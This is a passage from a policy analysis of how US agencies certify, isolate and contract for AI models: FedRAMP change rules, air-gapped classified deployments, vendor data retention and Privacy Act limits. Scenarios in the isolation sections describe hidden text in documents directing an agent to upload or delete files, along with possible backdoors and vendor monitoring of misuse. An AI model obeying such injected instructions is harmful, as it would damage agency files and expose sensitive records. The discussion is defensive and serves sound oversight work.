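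But some findings about a model's behavior would apply across agencies. If a model readily follows hidden instructions in a document, that weakness is likely to appear at the Agriculture Department as well as at GSA. Leaving each agency to discover it separately recreates the duplication that FedRAMP was meant to end. Small agencies may not test for behavior at all, and their officials could easily assume that a certificate covers more than it does. A shared set of behavioral tests, published with each model's security evidence, would help them without requiring FedRAMP to decide how safe a model must be.

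### When the vendor replaces the model

In August 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorized (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). When OpenAI announced the authorization in April, its most powerful model for agencies was GPT-5.5. One of the GPT-5.6 models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack a few weeks before that August release.

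FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes to a service by their effect on security. A change of certification class requires a new assessment, while routine maintenance requires no notice. The two categories in between are "transformative" changes, which alter the risks of a service or how customers must manage them, and "adaptive" changes, which cover most of the rest. The provider decides which category applies and must explain its choice to customers.

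The rules give "Adding models to existing approved AI services" as an example of an adaptive change, provided that agencies' data does not go to any new service. The provider must notify its customers within 10 business days after finishing an adaptive change. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, the earlier version for pilot participants such as OpenAI, contains the same example and deadline.

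On this reading, OpenAI did not need permission to add GPT-5.6. If it finished the change on August 4, the date of Kelley's report, it could have met the deadline by giving notice on August 18. By then, agency staff could have been using the new models for two weeks.

A transformative change requires much more warning. The provider must send customers its initial plans at least 30 business days before the change and its final plans at least 10 business days before. It must report again after making the change and after checking it. For GPT-5.6, the first notice would have been due in late June, but it would not have given agencies a veto. FedRAMP can require advance approval only as a condition of a corrective action plan or a similar agreement.

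FedRAMP has good reasons to prefer notice of changes over prior approval. Its older approach left agencies waiting for improvements that private customers already had, and an outdated model can carry its own risks. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes the process as a way to give government the latest capabilities "without undue delay" and says it still requires strict change management. Notices must include an analysis of the business or security impact and a summary of any new risks the provider has identified.

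The rules are weak in how they classify changes to AI. Their examples focus on where agencies' data goes. Training a model on federal data counts as transformative, as does adding an AI feature that sends the data to a new outside company. Replacing a model with a new one on the same servers counts as adaptive, even if the new one behaves quite differently. Treating the replacement as adaptive is defensible for a chatbot whose answers a clerk reads before using them, but much harder to defend for an agent. The new model gets the old one's login, tools and permissions, and the agency's earlier tests may no longer predict how it will use them.

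The pilot rules expect officials who sign an ATO to account for the risk that a provider will change its service. An official who approved ChatGPT Enterprise in May 2026 thus accepted in advance some risk from GPT-5.6, a model the official could not have tested. If the service allows it, an agency can reduce this problem by keeping each new model switched off until the agency has repeated its own tests. FedRAMP's rules do not require agencies to do this, or providers to report how a new model's behavior differs from the old one's.

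A provider can also use the same process to turn a chatbot into a more capable tool. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* listed only Chat mode as available to agencies, with Work mode "coming soon". OpenAI has promised agencies access to Codex, its coding agent, and intends to add features through change notices. An agent that edits and runs an agency's code probably handles federal data "in a different way", so adding it would be a transformative change, and agencies would get six weeks' warning. If part of the tool runs as an app on the agency's own computers, that part may fall outside FedRAMP's boundary, and the agency would have to review it on its own.

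### Who checks the provider's claims

Even for conventional security, certification is only as reliable as the review behind it. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), published by ProPublica, reports that FedRAMP's reviewers examined GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data, in late 2024. They found a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" and could not judge the system's overall security with confidence. The reviewers said Microsoft had failed for years to explain fully how it protects information as it moves between servers. FedRAMP approved the service anyway. Tony Sager, a computer scientist who spent over 30 years at the NSA, called the result "security theater".

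The reviewers complained that they could not tell whether GCC High was secure, so these findings do not establish that it was insecure. But a security review should be able to determine how data moves between servers, which is far easier to document than the behavior of a language model.

ProPublica also points to a conflict of interest, since providers hire and pay the firms that assess them. An assessor who is too strict may lose the next contract. Company auditors work under the same arrangement, but it still gives agencies a reason to want evidence they can check themselves.

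The FedRAMP 20x route makes it harder for a provider to leave a basic question unanswered for years, because the provider has to submit daily measurements, though it may still explain why it has no measure for a particular indicator. The route helps less with the problem of providers paying their own assessors, since they usually still do. The rules for Class C allow FedRAMP to carry out the assessment itself, which would remove that problem if the program had enough staff to do it often.

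Other governments rely less on a central certificate. Australia's Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) endorses individual assessors, who examine a service against the government's Information Security Manual. Their reports do not certify the service, and each agency has to read them and decide for itself. Providers generally pay these assessors too. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre publishes 14 principles for cloud security, and departments judge whether a provider's evidence meets them. Both approaches make it harder to mistake an assessment for the government's approval, but they require more work and expertise from each agency. The American system adds a central team that can challenge an assessor's report, although GCC High passed even after that team noticed the gaps.

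### Faster patching

FedRAMP also tightened its rules on security flaws in 2026. On June 10, CISA ordered agencies to give priority to the flaws that attackers are most likely to use. Six days later, FedRAMP (2026) announced that its new rules on finding and fixing flaws would become mandatory on December 7, almost six months earlier than planned. It judged that the monthly scans most Rev5 services relied on were not enough. Services that do not follow the new rules will lose their certification after March 7, 2027.

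In July, after a breach at the AI model host Hugging Face, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman said vendors that patch slowly should stay out of government, according to a Nextgov headline. FedRAMP's new rules also require providers to assume, unless they have evidence otherwise, that attackers can automate the use of any flaw. That assumption is sensible now that AI models can carry out attacks.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets the shortest deadlines for the most serious flaws that attackers can reach from the internet and can probably exploit. Class B providers have four days to reduce the danger, Class C providers two days, and Class D providers 12 hours. A partial fix that lowers the flaw's rating meets the deadline. FedRAMP's June notice calls these times maximums, but the rules use "should" for them and "must" for other requirements. A provider that misses a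 deadline may therefore have some grounds to dispute that it broke the rules.

The rules define a vulnerability broadly enough that some model failures might qualify. Providers have to check that their systems are "operating as intended", and even an out-of-date statement in the security record counts as a flaw to fix. A chatbot that reveals one user's conversation to another would surely qualify. A model that obeys instructions hidden in a claimant's letter arguably would too, although the rules do not mention such cases. Deadlines of a few days suit software that an engineer can correct and reinstall. Removing a tendency from a trained model usually takes longer, so the provider would have to add a filter, restrict what the model can reach or withdraw the feature.

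## Government clouds, classified networks and air-gapped models

FedRAMP's classes grade the security evidence for unclassified cloud services. An agency with more sensitive information must also decide how much to separate the computers that run a model from those that serve the public. More separation makes the data harder for outsiders to reach. It can also cut the vendor off from its own model, so that it can't interfere with the model or help when something goes wrong.

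### Four degrees of separation

The least isolated arrangement is a commercial service sold on government terms. An agency that buys ChatGPT Enterprise gets much the same product as a private company, and relies on the contract, the settings and the FedRAMP certificate to protect its data.

A government-only cloud region runs on computers that the provider reserves for public bodies and their contractors. Microsoft's version is Azure Government. A classified cloud connects only to classified networks, though a company usually still runs it for several agencies, using staff with security clearances.

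An air-gapped installation sits in the agency's own building, or travels with a military unit, and works without any link to the vendor. Vendors use the term more loosely, and Microsoft (2026) describes its Secret and Top Secret clouds as air-gapped. An air gap means separation from the internet and all less trusted networks, which a classified cloud can also have. The practical difference is who maintains the machines. The provider does most of this work in a classified cloud, while much of it may fall to the agency in a separate installation.

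The Defense Department sorts cloud services by impact level (IL), which depends on how sensitive the data is. Its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) maintains the scale, which is separate from FedRAMP's classes and from the low, moderate and high ratings that agencies give their own systems. The definitions below follow Second Front Systems, a company that hosts software for the military.

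| Arrangement | Usual level | What it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial service with government terms | IL2 | Public information and non-critical mission information |
| Government-only cloud region | IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personal and health records |
| Government-only cloud region | IL5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems |
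| Classified cloud or air-gapped installation | IL6 | Information up to Secret |
| Classified cloud or air-gapped installation | Outside the scale | Top Secret information |

In the middle of the table, arrangements correspond only loosely to levels. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, Google holds approvals for IL2, IL4 and IL5 on Google Cloud, where customers must use Assured Workloads, a package of extra controls. A customer can therefore reach IL5 without moving to a separate region.

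IL6 requires physical separation. Every site that holds the data must have dedicated infrastructure for classified work, as Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* explains. Assessors start from FedRAMP's High requirements and add the Defense Department's own controls.

Top Secret clouds follow a different rule, Intelligence Community Directive 503. DISA's cloud guide once had a section on levels above Secret, but DISA removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* refers to "Impact Level 7" networks without defining the term, which probably means networks above Secret.

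### How a model gets behind an air gap

Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how Google installs this isolated cloud. Google first surveys the site for space, power, cooling and connectivity, and a supplier ships the racks of hardware. Someone downloads the software on a computer with internet access, copies it to a portable drive, carries the drive inside and uploads the files to the isolated machines. Model weights are also files, so they presumably enter in much the same way.

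The operator then compares checksums. A checksum is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and even a tiny change to the file will almost certainly produce a different string. If the checksum of the copy on the inside matches the one Google supplied, the drive delivered what Google sent. The comparison detects a damaged copy, or one swapped along the way if the attacker could not also replace Google's checksum, but it cannot detect a flaw that the model already had when it left Google.

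Once installed, the weights sit on computers that the vendor may not control. The most detailed public account of this comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department. It concerns Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security agencies. Anthropic's only role in deployment is to hand the model to the department or a prime contractor. After that, it cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic supplied the evidence for these facts and had an interest in playing down its control, which the department had called a security risk, but the government offered nothing to rebut that evidence.

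The installed model is also static, so it does not learn from what people type. Gizmodo reports that the isolated GPT-4 Microsoft built for intelligence agencies works the same way. One analyst's report therefore cannot reach a colleague's answer by changing the model, but it could still do so if the software around the model stores the report where the colleague's searches will find it.

Anthropic cannot patch Claude the way companies patch conventional software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the department then test the replacement before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that mimic real work and compare its behavior with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

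Very little data has to leave an air-gapped installation. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists audit logging, alerting and monitoring among the services approved for Secret data, so an agency can keep the resulting records in its own environment. The list also includes tools for linking networks, so an air-gapped installation may well be connected to other classified systems. To use a result on a less secret network, staff must follow the agency's procedures for moving information between the two.

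### The main offerings

Microsoft put a GPT-4 model on an isolated cloud for intelligence agencies in May 2024. An executive told Bloomberg that no major language model had run fully separated from the internet before (Fortune, 2024). Official approval followed in September 2024 for IL4 and IL5 and in early 2025 for Secret and Top Secret, according to Phillips (2025) in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*.

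Scientific American reports that Claude, which reached a Palantir platform for data up to Secret in late 2024, was the first model inside classified systems. The claim that Microsoft's model was first can also be right, because Microsoft had installed it by then but did not yet have Top Secret authorization for the service.

GPT-5.2 became available in Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds on January 15, 2026. About six weeks earlier, Microsoft had announced newer Nvidia chips for the same clouds. An isolated cloud cannot use the public cloud's computing power, so a model that needs better hardware cannot run there until someone installs that hardware.

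In January 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies could run inside their own Azure cloud. In February 2026, it agreed to supply models for classified military networks. ChatGPT Mil, its version for the military, became available on GenAI.mil in August 2026.

Google's isolated cloud is approved for both Secret and Top Secret work. Palmer (2025) announced the IL6 authorization in May 2025. That authorization also covers a portable appliance, a wheeled case that holds three server blades and a network switch. Google installs the system, and the customer is then responsible for tasks such as updates and monitoring. The April 2026 list of approved services included Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash but gave no version numbers, so an outsider cannot tell how current the models are.

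GenAI.mil is less isolated than its military address might suggest. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the portal's models have cleared IL5, which does not cover classified work. At launch, the Department of War promoted Gemini's ability to check its answers against Google Search, which requires some path to the public web. Depending on how Google built the feature, words from a user's question may be sent out as a search query.

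The Defense Department is phasing out Claude Gov. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on September 10, 2026, that about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department has agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. An agreement to deploy a model is weaker evidence of use than a working system, and Michael's figure does not show how the work is divided among the replacements.

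### Versions that refuse less

Most of these products are commercial models run in a more secure location, but Claude Gov is a separate set of models. Anthropic says it built them using feedback from government customers and put them through the same safety testing as other Claude models. They reportedly refuse less often when a user gives them classified material.

An ordinary model might refuse to summarize a captured manual for making explosives, even for an analyst whose job is to do so. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a similar problem in 2025, when the commercial Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The CDC does mostly unclassified work, so the need for different refusals extends beyond classified networks.

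The commercial Claude comes with software safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. The scores do not affect the model, and Anthropic cannot see them.

A lower refusal rate is useful to the analyst, but it also removes an obstacle for a cleared employee who wants the model's help with something forbidden. An agency could judge this tradeoff better by running the two versions on the same documents and counting both wrongful refusals and harmful answers, since descriptions such as "refuses less" do not provide those numbers.

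### What isolation stops

Suppose an intelligence office runs an agent on a Secret network to read and file incoming reports. A hacker on the public internet cannot log in to the network. If a report contains hidden text telling the agent to upload the office's files to a website, the upload fails because the network has no route there. The vendor cannot train on the reports, and an intruder who breaks into the vendor's offices cannot read them.

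But the hidden text could instead tell the agent to delete the files, and the air gap would not prevent that. Intelligence offices collect documents from adversaries, so some hostile text is likely to reach them in routine work. The agent could also cause harm without an attacker, for example by moving a report to a folder open to people without the right clearance. Wide permissions are at least as dangerous here as on an ordinary network because the files are more sensitive. Officials may also grant such permissions more readily if they think the network is safe.

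Narrow permissions limit this damage. An expert quoted by Scientific American described Claude as confined to "tightly controlled corners of a classified environment" and unconnected to anything that could launch a weapon. That was reassuring for a tool that summarizes intelligence, but it would be less so for an agent that can send orders or change records. Vendors are moving toward such agents. In January 2026, Microsoft listed better support for agents among its next steps for the classified clouds.

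Isolating a model also does not fix any faults in its weights. The Defense Department warned that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", but it conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The concession helps Anthropic more than the department, since the same doubt applies to every model on the department's networks. Testing before deployment should find many faults, but it could easily miss one that appears only in rare circumstances.

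### Losing the vendor's help

A company that runs a public chatbot sees attacks on it from millions of users. When somebody discovers a phrase that defeats the safeguards, the company can add a filter within hours, and every customer benefits. An isolated copy of the model does not get the filter until somebody carries it in. The company also cannot see misuse of that copy, so the agency has to monitor it. Claude Gov's risk scores are useful only if someone at the agency reads them and has the authority to act.

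OpenAI claims to have avoided this loss. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement in which the company runs its own safety software and updates its classifiers, programs that flag or block forbidden uses. Company employees with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. The company says this will let it "independently verify" that the department respects its limits.

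If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, vendors can keep some visibility on a classified network as long as they have cleared staff there. In the post, OpenAI does not say how much of the classified traffic those staff can see. The approach would not suit a portable appliance, because OpenAI has ruled out running its models on devices in the field.

The arrangement may also conflict with later policy. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that their personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A new classifier prevents a use whenever it blocks a request. OpenAI could ask officials to approve each update, but then a fix that takes hours on the public service might take days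 or weeks on the classified one. A model that the vendor cannot access satisfies the memorandum more easily, but the agency must then find and fix problems itself.

### The lag behind public models

NSPM-11 also orders agencies to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. The delivery gap has shrunk a great deal, judging by OpenAI's models on Microsoft's isolated clouds.

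| Model | Public release | Isolated version | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024, before authorization | About 14 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2025, Top Secret | About 8 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | January 2026, Secret and Top Secret | About 5 weeks |

Three models from one supplier are a small sample, and the first two lags include the wait for the service's initial approval. Later models could be added to a service that was already approved.

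Delivery time also understates how far behind users can fall, because they keep each model until the next one arrives. On September 9, 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 for Azure Government, about five weeks after agencies could get it through ChatGPT Enterprise. The post did not mention the Secret or Top Secret clouds. The latest model Microsoft had announced for them on its government blog was still GPT-5.2, which was by then almost nine months old. Newer models may have reached classified users without an announcement or by another route. Michael said that people using Maven, Palantir's military software, had seen "newer versions" of ChatGPT.

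Delays occur on unclassified systems too. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February 2026, and an OpenAI official said in June that it should be ready in "early July", according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It opened on August 31, about eight weeks late.

A current model may still lack the features that make it useful. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, but the official also gave specific reasons, saying that GenAI.mil could not connect to other software, work inside an email inbox or let the official build agents. The department counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the same platform, so the official probably meant agents that can act outside the chat window. Some of these limits are deliberate. An agent with access to an inbox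 can read and send a great deal of mail, and an agency has good reason to decide what the agent may do before granting that access.

Replacing a model can take much longer than delivering one. On March 5, 2026, the department gave its components 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. Nine days after the deadline, by Michael's account, about a tenth of the classified work had still not moved. The department had strong political reasons to hurry and other vendors eager to help. Six months may therefore be a realistic estimate for an agency that must stop using a model it has built many tools around. Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never again rely on a single model, and NSPM-11 also calls for several vendors.

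The memorandum gave agencies until October 3, 2026, to update their procurement processes so they can bring in the most advanced models quickly, but it does not set a maximum delay. By the same date, defense and intelligence leaders had to submit standard methods for testing AI. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, supports this combination of speed and safeguards but warns that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it" (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

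Some of the lag is worth keeping. In five weeks of public use, millions of people will find faults that a government test team would miss, and the agency can read about them before it installs the model. Waiting nine months adds little to that benefit and leaves staff with a weaker tool whose flaws outsiders have had longer to study. It is better to cut the time a model spends waiting for paperwork or hardware than the time spent testing it. Testing matters more for an isolated model than for a public one because faults are harder to correct after the model is installed.

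Agencies could also start testing earlier. A separate White House order in June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day period in which the government can preview new models before their public release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Breaking Defense, 2026). An agency that tested a model during this period might have it ready for its classified network soon after the public release. The vendor would have to agree to take part, and the agency would need a test system that closely resembles the classified one, with the same tools and permissions.

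## What data may be entered and what the vendor may do with it

An agency with an approved model must still tell its staff what data they may enter. It also needs a contract that limits what the vendor may do with that data, because secure servers do not prevent the vendor from using it.

### Kinds of government data

Public information is anything the agency has already released. Personal information identifies a particular individual. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is all unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect, including many personal records and police files. Classified information is information that officials have formally judged could damage national security if disclosed.

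| Kind of data | Example | Where staff may usually enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | A published guide to benefits | A public chatbot, if the agency allows one |
| Personal | A claimant's medical history | An approved tool, after a privacy review |
| Controlled unclassified | A company's confidential bid for a contract | An approved tool with at least moderate security |
| Law enforcement | An open fraud investigation | An approved tool that also meets the rules of whoever supplied the records |
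| Classified | A report from an informant abroad | A model on a network cleared for that level |

Agencies set different limits on what data may be entered. In late 2023 DHS allowed only the data in the first row, while the military's GenAI.mil now accepts controlled unclassified information. *Google Gemini*, a staff guide from Britain's environment department, Defra, allows the free version of Gemini for personal use only and the enterprise version for all government work. Defra objects that the free version saves chats for 18 months, uses them to improve Google's AI and may show them to human reviewers.

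The first objection is weaker than it looks, because 18 months is also Google's default for organizations that keep their chat history. Their administrators can change it to 3 or 36 months. The real advantages of the enterprise version are that the department controls the history and Google does not train on it.

In its guide for public bodies, Anthropic allows controlled unclassified information in Claude for Government, which it lists as authorized at FedRAMP's High level. It limits technical data covered by the arms export rules to Amazon's Bedrock service, and Secret data to Amazon's Secret region. Anthropic also considers its ordinary Claude Enterprise suitable for controlled unclassified information, based on an outside firm's attestation that the product meets NIST SP 800-171, a standard for contractors and other organizations outside the federal government. The attestation may help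 a contractor, but Claude Enterprise has no FedRAMP authorization, so a federal agency that relied on the attestation alone would be skipping FedRAMP.

A vendor's list therefore cannot determine what data staff may enter. OpenAI says that use of its FedRAMP product is subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions.

### Four things a vendor can do with a prompt

Suppose a clerk pastes a claimant's letter into an approved chatbot. The vendor has to process the letter with the model to produce an answer. It may then store the letter and the answer, and its staff may read them to check for abuse, such as an attempt to plan a crime. It may also use them to train a later model. An agency has to accept the processing, but it can negotiate over storage, staff review and training.

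Two sets of American rules affect that negotiation. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets out OMB's policy on buying AI, known as M-25-22. It applies to contracts that agencies have put out for bids since the end of September 2025, and to older ones when agencies extend them. GSA's new contract clause on language models took effect on October 19, 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, including those that users accept with a click. The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

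Processing often involves companies other than the vendor. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause gives hosting, support, security and maintenance firms access to government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Live web search can also send data outside the service. In the web version of ChatGPT for FedRAMP customers, OpenAI instead searches its own stored copies of web pages. This should keep the question inside the service, but the results may be out of date.

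Vought asks agencies to ensure that a vendor keeps their information only when "reasonably necessary" for the contract's purposes. He gives no number of days, so each agency has to choose one. Conversations in OpenAI's FedRAMP product follow the retention policy of the agency's own workspace, and archiving a conversation does not change how long it stays there. When an agency moves from the commercial product, OpenAI can copy its conversations but not the files that users attached, so sensitive documents may remain in the old workspace unless somebody deletes them.

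Vought's provisions on government data do not separately address review by the vendor's staff. An agency could argue that such review goes beyond what the contract needs, and a vendor could reply that it cannot run a safe service without it. The vendor's own terms therefore matter most. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* allows the company to keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days and have authorized employees assess them. Google does not train on these prompts, and customers can ask to opt out of the logging. By default, Google Cloud exempts customers with a Master Agreement from human review for at least one model, a version of Gemini 4 that is more permissive about cybersecurity. An agency that buys through a reseller should find out which agreement covers it.

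Google's abuse logs also fall outside the protection of customer-managed encryption keys, which some customers use to control who can decrypt their data. An agency that relies on those keys loses that protection for the prompts Google's software has flagged, which may be among the most sensitive in government work. An investigator's legitimate question about bomb-making or child abuse may trigger an alert, and the prompt may contain details of an open case. The FBI generally requires background checks for people who can read unencrypted criminal justice information, and a vendor's abuse reviewers may not have passed them.

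Training is the hardest of the four to undo, because a vendor that deletes a stored letter still cannot easily remove what a model has learned from it. The model may later repeat part of the letter to a stranger. Vought wants contracts to "permanently prohibit" vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public inputs and outputs without the agency's explicit consent. This is slightly softer than a direct ban because it appears in a list of what agencies' contracting processes "should address". According to PubKGroup, GSA's June 2026 draft clause also prohibited training on government data or using it commercially.

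The main vendors' terms match this policy fairly well. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products unless the customer has "explicitly opted in", according to the wording captured in July 2026 by ConductAtlas' *OpenAI enterprise privacy*. Google needs the customer's prior permission or instruction to do so, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Both exceptions depend on consent, so an agency should decide who can give it. Otherwise, an administrator might commit the whole agency by changing a setting.

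The data guarantee in FedRAMP's AI criteria limits only where the results of training may go, so an agency could have a private model trained on its old case files under either rule. That model might reveal one claimant's details to a clerk working on another claim, since neither rule restricts what training data the model may reproduce inside the agency.

M-25-22 also has large gaps. It exempts the intelligence agencies, AI that is part of a national security system, and common commercial products such as a word processor that suggests text. GSA's clause covers AI-enabled document tools, which narrows the last gap for agencies that buy under it. Neither the memo nor the clause generally covers a contractor's internal use of AI. A consultant could paste an agency's draft into a chatbot at their firm, and the agency might learn of it only if the contract required disclosure. Vought tells agencies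 only to consider such a requirement.

### Zero retention and abuse detection

Some agencies would prefer zero data retention, under which the vendor processes a prompt, returns the answer and stores neither. Anthropic requires zero retention for customers that sign its agreement on protected health information, and that agreement excludes some features, including web search. On Google's agent platform, customers have to take specific steps to get zero retention. An agency with a no-training contract may wrongly assume that it also has zero retention.

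If the vendor stores no conversations, an intruder cannot steal them, a court cannot order the vendor to produce them, and a curious employee cannot look them up. These benefits are substantial when the conversations include a claimant's medical history.

A vendor that keeps no prompts cannot fully investigate an incident afterwards. Suppose a thief takes over a clerk's account and uses the chatbot for six weeks to extract bank details from claimants' letters, a few at a time. Each request looks like ordinary office work, so a filter that checks prompts one by one raises no alarm. When a bank reports the fraud, the vendor has no earlier prompts to search, so it cannot tell the agency which claimants to warn or check whether the thief has used the same method at other agencies.

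Google's abuse logs do not keep everything, so a 90-day log would help only if the vendor's software had flagged the prompts. For some powerful models from other developers, which it designates "Advanced AI", Google Cloud applies a more rigorous system that includes logging prompts and responses. If other vendors do the same, agencies may find it harder to get zero retention for the models they most want to use.

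The agency can hold the data instead. OpenAI offers its FedRAMP customers a Compliance API, which lets an organization retrieve its users' conversations for its own archive. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the customer organization can access and control what its users submit to Claude's workplace plans, and must tell users that it can. With its own copies, the agency could search the six weeks of prompts itself and send the vendor only the relevant ones.

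For a large agency with a security team, the best arrangement is probably zero retention by the vendor and an archive kept by the agency. Investigators get what they need, and the vendor has little data to lose. But if a small agency turns on zero retention and never sets up its own archive, nobody can investigate. Such an agency would be safer letting the vendor store the data for a short period, under a contract that specifies who may look at it. An agency that holds the conversations itself must also follow records law on how long to keep them.

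Even if an agency keeps a good archive, only the vendor can compare activity across its customers, and it needs to retain some information to do so. A vendor could delete the text of each prompt but keep a risk score and timestamp. This would reveal a burst of suspicious requests at several agencies, though even records without text can disclose sensitive information.

### How harmless items become sensitive

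Requests that contain nothing secret can reveal sensitive information when read together. At an agency that inspects factories without warning, one employee might ask a chatbot to translate a safety notice into Vietnamese, another might ask for hotels near a small town in Ohio, and a third might ask for a summary of the public rules on storing ammonia. If the town has one ammonia plant with many Vietnamese-speaking workers, anyone who sees all three requests can guess where the inspectors are going.

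The Space Force cited this risk when it paused generative AI in 2023, and GSA now addresses a version of it in contracts. GSA's clause defines "government usage context" as records created by the government's use of the model that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Records can qualify together even if none does alone. The definition resembles a test from Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University. She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that it "helps clarify the line" between protecting sensitive information and letting vendors run a good product.

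The definition is useful because it covers usage records as well as the text of prompts. A sudden rise in late-night use by one office could reveal that something is happening there, even to someone who cannot read the prompts. But the definition will be hard to apply, because a vendor needs some usage records to send bills and fix faults, and it may not know which of them would reveal something to a foreign intelligence service.

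Combining information inside the agency is also a risk. Secrecy rules have long allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that the separate facts do not. This worked tolerably well when a person assembled the compilation and could notice that it had become sensitive. An AI agent can search hundreds of files and write such a summary in a minute, on a network approved only for the individual files. Checking the sensitivity of each file before it is entered would not catch this, so somebody also has to check the output.

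### An assistant on a shared drive

Most current rules concern what staff put into a model. But once an agency connects the model to its files, staff can expose sensitive material without pasting anything.

Suppose the benefits office has a shared drive with 60,000 files. In 2019, a manager going on leave shared a folder of personnel files with "everyone in the office" so a deputy could access it, and never changed the setting back. Nobody noticed, because the folder had a dull name and was five levels down.

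The office then links an assistant to the drive. A clerk planning the holiday rota asks who is likely to be away in December. The software searches for files about absences and finds a letter about a colleague's cancer treatment in the old folder. It confirms that the clerk's account has permission to open the letter, and the model then reports that the colleague will be away for treatment until January.

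Nobody attacked the system, and the assistant followed every permission. Google promises that Gemini will automatically apply an organization's "existing controls". This is the right design, but it also carries over any mistakes in those controls. For years the office had relied on nobody finding the folder, and a good search tool removes that protection. The result would be worse if the assistant used a single account of its own with access to the whole drive, because the software would then check the assistant's permissions instead of the clerk's.

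The office could prevent much of this before switching the assistant on. It could list every folder open to all staff and ask the owners to justify that access, then connect a few reviewed folders first and add others later. A tester could also log in as an ordinary clerk and ask about salaries, illnesses and complaints, which would probably have found the letter within minutes. An office that bought the assistant to save time may be tempted to skip these steps.

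An agent might also email the detail about the colleague's treatment to the whole office. Agencies will face this risk more often as the products gain features. OpenAI, for example, now lists Work mode, Codex and automations for the desktop version of its FedRAMP product.

### Limits under the Privacy Act

The letter about the colleague's treatment may also raise a legal problem. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what agencies do with records about citizens and permanent residents that they keep in a system and retrieve by name or another identifier. An agency generally needs a person's written consent to disclose such a record, unless an exception applies. One exception allows disclosure to employees of the same agency who need the record to do their jobs. The clerk did not need a medical letter to plan a rota, so the permission setting that let the clerk open it does not make the disclosure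 lawful.

Another exception allows a "routine use" that is compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must announce these uses publicly in advance. An address that a claimant gave to receive payments may therefore be available for mailing a notice about those payments, but an agency would struggle to justify giving it to a vendor to improve a commercial product. When a contractor runs a system of these records for an agency, the agency must apply the Act's requirements to the contractor.

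AI search may also bring more files under the Act. A folder of old meeting notes that staff open by date is probably not a system of records. But if staff start asking an AI assistant what the notes contain about particular people, the agency may be retrieving information by name in practice, and it may have to publish a notice describing the system. Vought requires agencies to involve their senior privacy officials early in any purchase of AI that will handle personal information, which is the right time to ask how staff will search the files.

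Congress added rules on computer matching in 1988. They apply mainly when agencies compare sets of records by computer to check who is eligible for federal benefits or to recover payments. The agencies must have a written agreement that states the purpose and legal authority for the match, get approval from an internal board, and notify the public. Before they cut anyone's benefits because of a match, they must generally verify the information independently and give the person a chance to contest it.

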